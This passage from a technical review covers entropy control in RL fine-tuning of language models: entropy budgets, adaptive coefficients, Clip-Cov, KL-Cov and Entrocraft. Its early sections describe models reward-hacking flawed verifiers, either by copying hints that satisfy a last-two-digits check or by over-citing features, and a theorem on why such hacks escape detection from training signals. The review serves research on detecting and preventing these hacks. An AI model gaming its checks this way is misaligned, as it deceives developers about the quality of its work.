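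Moya and colleagues also produced the effect in Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They asked it to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits of the result, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected responses, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the checker then accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

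#### What entropy can reveal about such hacks

In the digit task, a policy that always follows the rules gives one answer to each prompt, and so does a policy that always copies the hint. Answer entropy is zero in both cases.

Moya and colleagues prove a broader limit on detection. They compare a case where every accepted response is correct with one where some are hacks. If the checker accepts the same responses in both cases, training proceeds identically, because it doesn't use correctness itself. The complete training records, which contain the prompts, responses and rewards along with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients, then have the same distribution, so any alarm based on them goes off equally often in both cases. This includes alarms based on entropy, which is calculated from the policy's probabilities.

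The theorem rules out guaranteed detection, but a sharp fall in entropy can still be evidence of hacking if developers know from earlier runs that hacks on a certain task tend to follow a template. They can know this only if someone checked whether the earlier responses were correct. The same limit applies to prevention. A rule that uses only the policy and the checker's rewards, such as an entropy bonus, can't guarantee that hacks become rarer without also making correct responses rarer.

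### Detectors with outside information

Developers can get a more direct warning when they know what an exploit would look like. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain the decisions of access-control rules, which allow or block a request according to ten features. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could work out exactly which features determined each decision. The researchers could therefore train a model on a flawed reward and score every response with the true reward.

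One flawed verifier checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were sufficient to determine the decision, so a model could satisfy it by citing nearly everything. In two runs that trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this verifier, the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 and 0.639, while two runs with the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905. The flawed verifier's final score in the first run was 0.940. The average number of citations rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one flawed run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, and was outside the range of the harmless runs within the first third of training. Responses became slightly shorter, so monitoring their length would have missed the hack.

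The main results of Arunkumar and colleagues and of Moya and colleagues don't include entropy curves, so neither study directly tests entropy as a warning of hacking. It would probably be a weak warning in the access-control task, because a policy that always cites the same eight features would have low entropy, as would one that always cites the right three.

The number of steps without a learning signal was also ambiguous. It was 68 and 51 out of 150 in the two hacked runs, compared with 11 and 24 in the runs with the exact reward. But it was highest, at 137, with a verifier that checked the decision but not the explanation. That reward quickly reached its ceiling, and the true reward changed little, ending at 0.714. In a repeat with different software, one run with this verifier lost about as much true reward as a hacked run, while its training reward stayed at the ceiling.

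Developers can also examine the verifier before training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of test explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The verifier that checked sufficiency did so in 21% of cases, and the one that checked only the decision did so in 50%, no better than chance. They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. These figures, together with a short trial run to see how often the reward reached its ceiling, predicted the kind of failure but not its size. The sufficiency check reduced true reward by 0.218 in the original setting but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten repeats, and in three of those the loss was within two standard errors of zero.

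During training, Moya and colleagues used outside correctness labels for accepted responses to add a correction that made the known hacks less likely. The correction leaves out any component that would change the overall acceptance rate for a very small step, so probability taken from hacks goes to correct responses. Accuracy on the digit task was 97.2% when they labelled every accepted response and 95.2% when they labelled a quarter of them. Those labels were exact, and mistaken labels could weaken the correction.

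Other detectors examine a model's internal workings. Wang and colleagues list tracking latent structure (patterns in a model's internal representations) as one way to monitor training, and Moya and colleagues cite a method for finding hacks in gradients. These signals contain far more detail than average entropy. But if they come only from the policy and the checker's rewards, the limit on guaranteed detection still applies, and developers need examples of known hacks to learn which patterns matter.

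| Signal | What it needs besides the policy | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Nothing | Rose in overoptimized Pythia runs and fell in stable ones |
| KL divergence | The starting model | Similar values were tolerable in two Pythia models and harmful in a third |
| Citations per explanation | Knowledge of the likely exploit | Rose early in the runs that learned to cite too much |
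| Test of the verifier before training | Sample responses of known quality | Predicted the kind of failure but not its size |
| Correctness labels during training | A trusted judge for some accepted responses | Raised accuracy on the digit task from 2.2% to at least 95.2% |

A large rise or fall in entropy can be a reason to inspect responses. In online preference training, an unexpected rise deserves at least as much attention as a fall. In either case, the developer cannot tell whether quality has suffered until someone judges a sample of responses by a standard other than the training reward.

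## Setting and enforcing an entropy budget

Developers could apply an entropy budget in two ways. With a stopping rule, they measure entropy without adjusting the training process, and end the run once the model has lost a set share of its starting entropy. With a controlled target, they set the entropy themselves, adjusting the training process throughout the run so that entropy stays at a chosen level or follows a chosen path.

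### Stopping at a share of the starting entropy

The entropy-performance law of Cui and colleagues, R = −a exp(H) + b, can be used to convert lost entropy into a share of the predicted accuracy gain. Let H₀ be the entropy before training and H the current entropy.

1. The gain so far is R(H) − R(H₀) = a(exp(H₀) − exp(H)).
2. If entropy fell all the way to zero, the gain would be a(exp(H₀) − 1).
3. Dividing the gain so far by the full gain gives

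share of predicted gain = (exp(H₀) − exp(H)) / (exp(H₀) − 1).

The constants a and b cancel, so a developer needs only two entropy readings and no benchmark results. A model whose entropy has fallen from 0.6 nats to 0.1 has lost 83% of its entropy and made about 87% of the predicted gain. To stop at 90% of the gain, the developer would end training when entropy reached 0.079 nats. With this starting entropy, the two percentages never differ by more than 7.5 points, so a simple limit on the share of entropy lost would work almost as well.

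The formula was derived from the law rather than found by experiment, so it holds only where the law does. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit, entropy rose from 0.37 to 0.54 nats, while average accuracy in mathematics rose from 20.4% to 44.0%. For that run, the formula would give a share of the predicted gain of about −60%.

The rule is also much less precise late in training, when entropy falls very slowly, than early on, when most of the gain is still to come. Suppose the developer sets the limit at 0.03 nats, which corresponds to 96% of the predicted gain, and each reading may be off by 0.02 nats. The true share could then be anywhere from 94% to 99%. Based on the average timing Cui and colleagues reported, entropy takes roughly 900 steps to fall by 0.02 nats this late in a run, so the error could move the stopping point by hundreds of steps. During the first 200 steps,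 the same error would move it by about 9 steps.

### Fixed bonuses and penalties

The simplest way to control entropy is to add a term to the training objective. Cui and colleagues tried one such term, an entropy bonus, with four fixed coefficients. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady, but the model did no better than the other baselines.

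In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with each of five fixed entropy coefficients. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005 and above, it eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, even though 0.0005 is a tenth of the coefficient that had worked for Cui and colleagues.

The right coefficient also depends on the data. In another pair of runs, He and colleagues kept the coefficient at 0.001 and changed only the set of mathematics problems. Entropy fell steadily with one set and rose steadily with the other.

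Cui and colleagues found that a KL penalty stabilized entropy but made performance worse. He and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 in the second stage of a run, and it pulled the policy back until its divergence from the starting model was close to zero. The policy's score on AIME 2024 then barely improved.

### Adaptive targets

He and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with one that responds to the current entropy. They set a target of 0.2 nats and start the coefficient c at zero. Each training step then works as follows:

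1. The system measures entropy on the sampled responses.
2. If entropy is at or below the target, the system adds an entropy bonus with coefficient c. If entropy is above the target, it adds no bonus.
3. For the next step, the system raises c by 0.005 if entropy was below the target and lowers c by 0.005 if entropy was above it.

Suppose entropy has just dropped below the target and is 0.19, 0.18 and then 0.17 nats in three successive steps. The bonus coefficients for those steps are 0, 0.005 and 0.010. If entropy then recovers to 0.21, the bonus switches off. Because the bonus applies only while entropy is below the target, the method can use coefficients that made the model collapse when they were constant. The rule sets a floor, since it never pushes entropy down. Read literally, the published formula would let c turn negative if entropy stayed above the target for long. He and colleagues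 state that the applied coefficient is never negative, so a working version presumably stops c at zero.

The entropy of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained by He and colleagues generally stayed at or above 0.2 nats throughout training, while its AIME 2024 score rose steadily. With four updates per batch, the rule prevented entropy collapse and improved test scores, but entropy became unstable. They advise against using the rule with that many updates, and suspect that an entropy bonus computed over the whole vocabulary also raises the probability of unsuitable tokens.

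Shen computed the entropy bonus over a reduced set of tokens and compared an adaptive coefficient with a constant one. The adaptive coefficient made training more stable and kept responses short, but did not improve accuracy. With the constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply midway through training, and responses grew longer and filled with repeated reasoning.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, control entropy from both sides by changing how much the model learns from successes and failures. Their coefficient is

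α = K_p e_t + K_i Σ e_k,

where e_t is the current entropy minus the target and the sum runs over the errors of all earlier steps. The system multiplies the training loss by 1 + α for tokens with positive advantages and by 1 − α for tokens with negative ones. It does this only for tokens with a probability above 0.95.

If entropy has been 0.05 nats below the target for the past 100 steps, then with the paper's settings of K_p = 1 and K_i = 0.01, the proportional and integral terms are each −0.05, so α is −0.1. The model learns 10% less from its confident successes and 10% more from its confident failures, which raises entropy.

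A correction based only on the current error disappears when the error does, so it can offset a constant drift only if entropy stays somewhat off target. Yang and colleagues prove that this gap remains when training makes several updates per batch, and that adding the sum of past errors removes it. In their experiment with four updates per batch, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 49.3% for GRPO, 52.2% for the correction without the sum and 54.7% with it.

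They also varied the target and trained for 2,000 steps at each level. For pass@N, N is 4 or 32, depending on the benchmark.

| Target entropy (nats) | Average accuracy (%) | pass@N (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.4 | 72.5 |
| 0.2 | 56.3 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 56.0 | 75.5 |

A higher target slightly lowered average accuracy and raised pass@N by 3.0 points. The evidence is weak, because four additional AIME problems account for 2.2 of those points. If the tradeoff is real, the best budget depends on whether users will take a model's first answer or check many answers and keep a correct one.

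No single entropy target is likely to suit every model and task. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* sets the target relative to the model's starting entropy and suggests that a moderate range below that level may work best, with the strength of encouragement to explore depending on task difficulty. *Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* argues that whether to raise or lower entropy can change during training. According to its theory, the effect of either depends on how far the distributions of successful and failed samples differ, so its method switches between the two.

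### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the two methods by Cui and colleagues, restrain only a minority of tokens, chosen from those with high covariance scores. A token's score is the product of its log-probability's and its advantage's deviations from their batch averages.

Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens that score between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and blocks their contribution to the gradient. KL-Cov selects the highest-scoring tokens, 0.2% of the batch for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one. It then penalizes changes in their probabilities relative to the policy that generated the responses, which is a recent version of the model, not the starting model.

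On seven mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6% with GRPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2%, respectively. About two thirds of KL-Cov's 6.4-point gain over GRPO on the larger model came from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each.

Developers can raise entropy by blocking more tokens in Clip-Cov or by increasing the penalty in KL-Cov, but neither method targets a particular value. Yang and colleagues found that entropy rose out of control under both methods when they made one update per batch instead of the eight that Cui and colleagues had made.

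### Scheduling the entropy curve

Li and colleagues treat entropy like a learning rate, as something to schedule over a whole run. Their method, Entrocraft, gives the policy an allowed entropy range and discards some of the sampled responses whenever entropy leaves it:

1. If entropy is below the range, the system discards responses with positive advantages, so the model learns from its failures and entropy rises.
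2. If entropy is above the range, the system discards responses with negative advantages, so the model learns from its successes and entropy falls.
3. If entropy is within the range, the system keeps all the responses.

Li and colleagues compared three entropy schedules on Qwen3-4B-Base. With a fixed target of 0.5 nats, entropy began to fluctuate sharply after about 200,000 training samples, and performance dropped. They attribute this to a successful model producing few failures, which leaves very little data for the steps that should raise entropy. The other two schedules lowered the target range from 0.6–0.7 nats to 0.1–0.2, one linearly and the other along a cosine curve. Both remained stable, and the linear schedule performed slightly better. It deliberately reduces entropy by about three quarters and controls only how fast it falls.

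The table gives average accuracy over 32 answers per question in the long runs, where Entrocraft used the straight-line schedule.

| Method | MATH500, 100,000 samples (%) | MATH500, 400,000 samples (%) | AIME 2025, 100,000 samples (%) | AIME 2025, 400,000 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2 | 76.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 76.0 | 78.8 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 76.5 | 77.5 | 10.9 | 15.0 |
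| Entrocraft | 76.9 | 79.9 | 13.1 | 16.2 |

Clip-Cov reached 79.7% on MATH500 at 300,000 samples, slightly ahead of Entrocraft, before its entropy exploded and its score fell. Li and colleagues claim that Entrocraft raises pass@32 on AIME 2025 by 50%, but their results for the 4-billion-parameter model show an increase from 40.0% to 46.7%, which is two more problems solved.

The benefit of entropy control seems to depend heavily on the setting. Yang and colleagues reported that EntroPIC beat GRPO by 3.5 points with one update per batch. When Li and colleagues ran EntroPIC as a baseline, it averaged 46.6% over three benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for GRPO.

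### Why controlled entropy stops measuring pressure

Once a controller holds entropy at a target, the entropy curve no longer indicates how hard training is pushing the policy. A steady entropy of 0.2 nats could come from a run in which the reward pushes the policy strongly towards a few responses and the controller counteracts this, or from a run in which the policy hardly changes. With a schedule, entropy falls, but at a pace the developer chose in advance.

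Several runs by He and colleagues illustrate the problem. They trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model at sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, using adaptive control to keep entropy around 0.2 nats, and the model learned more slowly at the lower temperature. They also tested the KL penalty with an entropy target of 0.2, and the policy returned almost to the starting model only when the penalty was applied. Jin and colleagues' controlled run fits the same argument, since average accuracy in mathematics more than doubled while entropy ended close to its starting level.

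Entropy becomes informative again when the controller can no longer hold it at its target. EntroPIC limits α to between −1 and 1, so if entropy kept falling at α = −1, that would mean the downward drift had exceeded what the controller could offset.

### The controller's effort as a possible gauge

Developers might log the coefficient the controller needs to keep entropy on budget as a measure of optimization pressure, much as a heater's fuel use indicates how cold it is outside. This is only a suggestion, because the methods in this section use their coefficients to steer training, not to measure pressure.

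Xu and colleagues provide the clearest candidate. They estimate how much each token's update would change entropy. Let L be the total decrease from updates that lower entropy and U the total increase from those that raise it. Their method multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ, with

λ = (L − U) / (L + U).

If L is 3 units and U is 1, λ is 0.5. Both totals become 1.5, and entropy should stay level.

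However, λ measures the imbalance between the updates, not their size. Doubling the learning rate doubles both L and U and leaves λ unchanged, although the policy moves twice as far. The difference L − U does double, and its sum over a run would estimate how much entropy the model would have lost without the correction. That sum would still depend on the training data and other influences besides the reward, and the estimate assumes separate logits for every context.

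The other controllers offer weaker gauges:

- The size of an entropy bonus is hard to interpret, since the same coefficient accompanied falling entropy on one dataset and rising entropy on another.
- The share of tokens that Clip-Cov or KL-Cov restrains is a setting that the developer chooses, so it doesn't respond to pressure.
- The number of responses that Entrocraft discards depends on the success rate. If entropy is too low and 7 of 8 responses are correct, only 1 remains, but if 2 are correct, 6 remain. Li and colleagues found that the remaining batches shrank as the model improved.

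A direct test would be to train one model towards the same entropy target at several learning rates, and also with coin-flip rewards. The accumulated L − U would be a useful gauge if runs with higher values also had higher KL divergence or lost more quality on other tasks, and if it stayed low when the rewards were random.

### What to log

No single curve is enough for using an entropy budget, so developers need a few measurements from the same checkpoints. Logging token entropy at every step adds almost no overhead. The other measurements require extra samples, and most of the checkpoints used for them should come early in training, when entropy changes fastest.

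1. Recipe and prompts: Record the training settings, including clipping limits and numerical precision, and use the same held-out prompts at every checkpoint. Jin and colleagues' clipping experiments and Wu and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks show how much settings and prompts can affect entropy.
2. Token entropy: Log it with response length, which grew along with entropy in Shen's run with a constant bonus, and separately for successful and failed responses, which differed at every endpoint in the study by Yu, Li and Wu. In a controlled run, also log the target and the controller's coefficient.
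3. Answer entropy: Measure it on tasks with short answers, since Wu and colleagues found that it can fall while token entropy rises. The controllers in this section act on token entropy, so they may leave answer entropy free to fall.
4. KL divergence from the starting model: Measure it on the same responses. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it predicted forgetting, and the runs by He and colleagues show that it can differ greatly under the same entropy target.
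5. Average accuracy and pass@k: Report both, since Yang and colleagues found that raising the entropy target moved them in opposite directions. In the GTPO runs of Yu, Li and Wu, pass@64 also fell as entropy came close to zero.
6. Held-out quality: Test the model on tasks outside its training domain, and judge some responses by a standard other than the training reward. Yang and colleagues compared three models that different teams had trained in mathematics from the same starting model. Their average scores in mathematics were similar, at 62.1%, 63.7% and 65.4%, but their scores on LiveCodeBench were 0.4%, 0% and 40.9%, compared with 28.3% for the starting model. The training recipes differed, so entropy control may not explain the gap, but the mathematics scores alone would have hidden it. For flawed checkers, the limit on detection that Moya and colleagues proved gives a stronger reason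 to use an outside standard.
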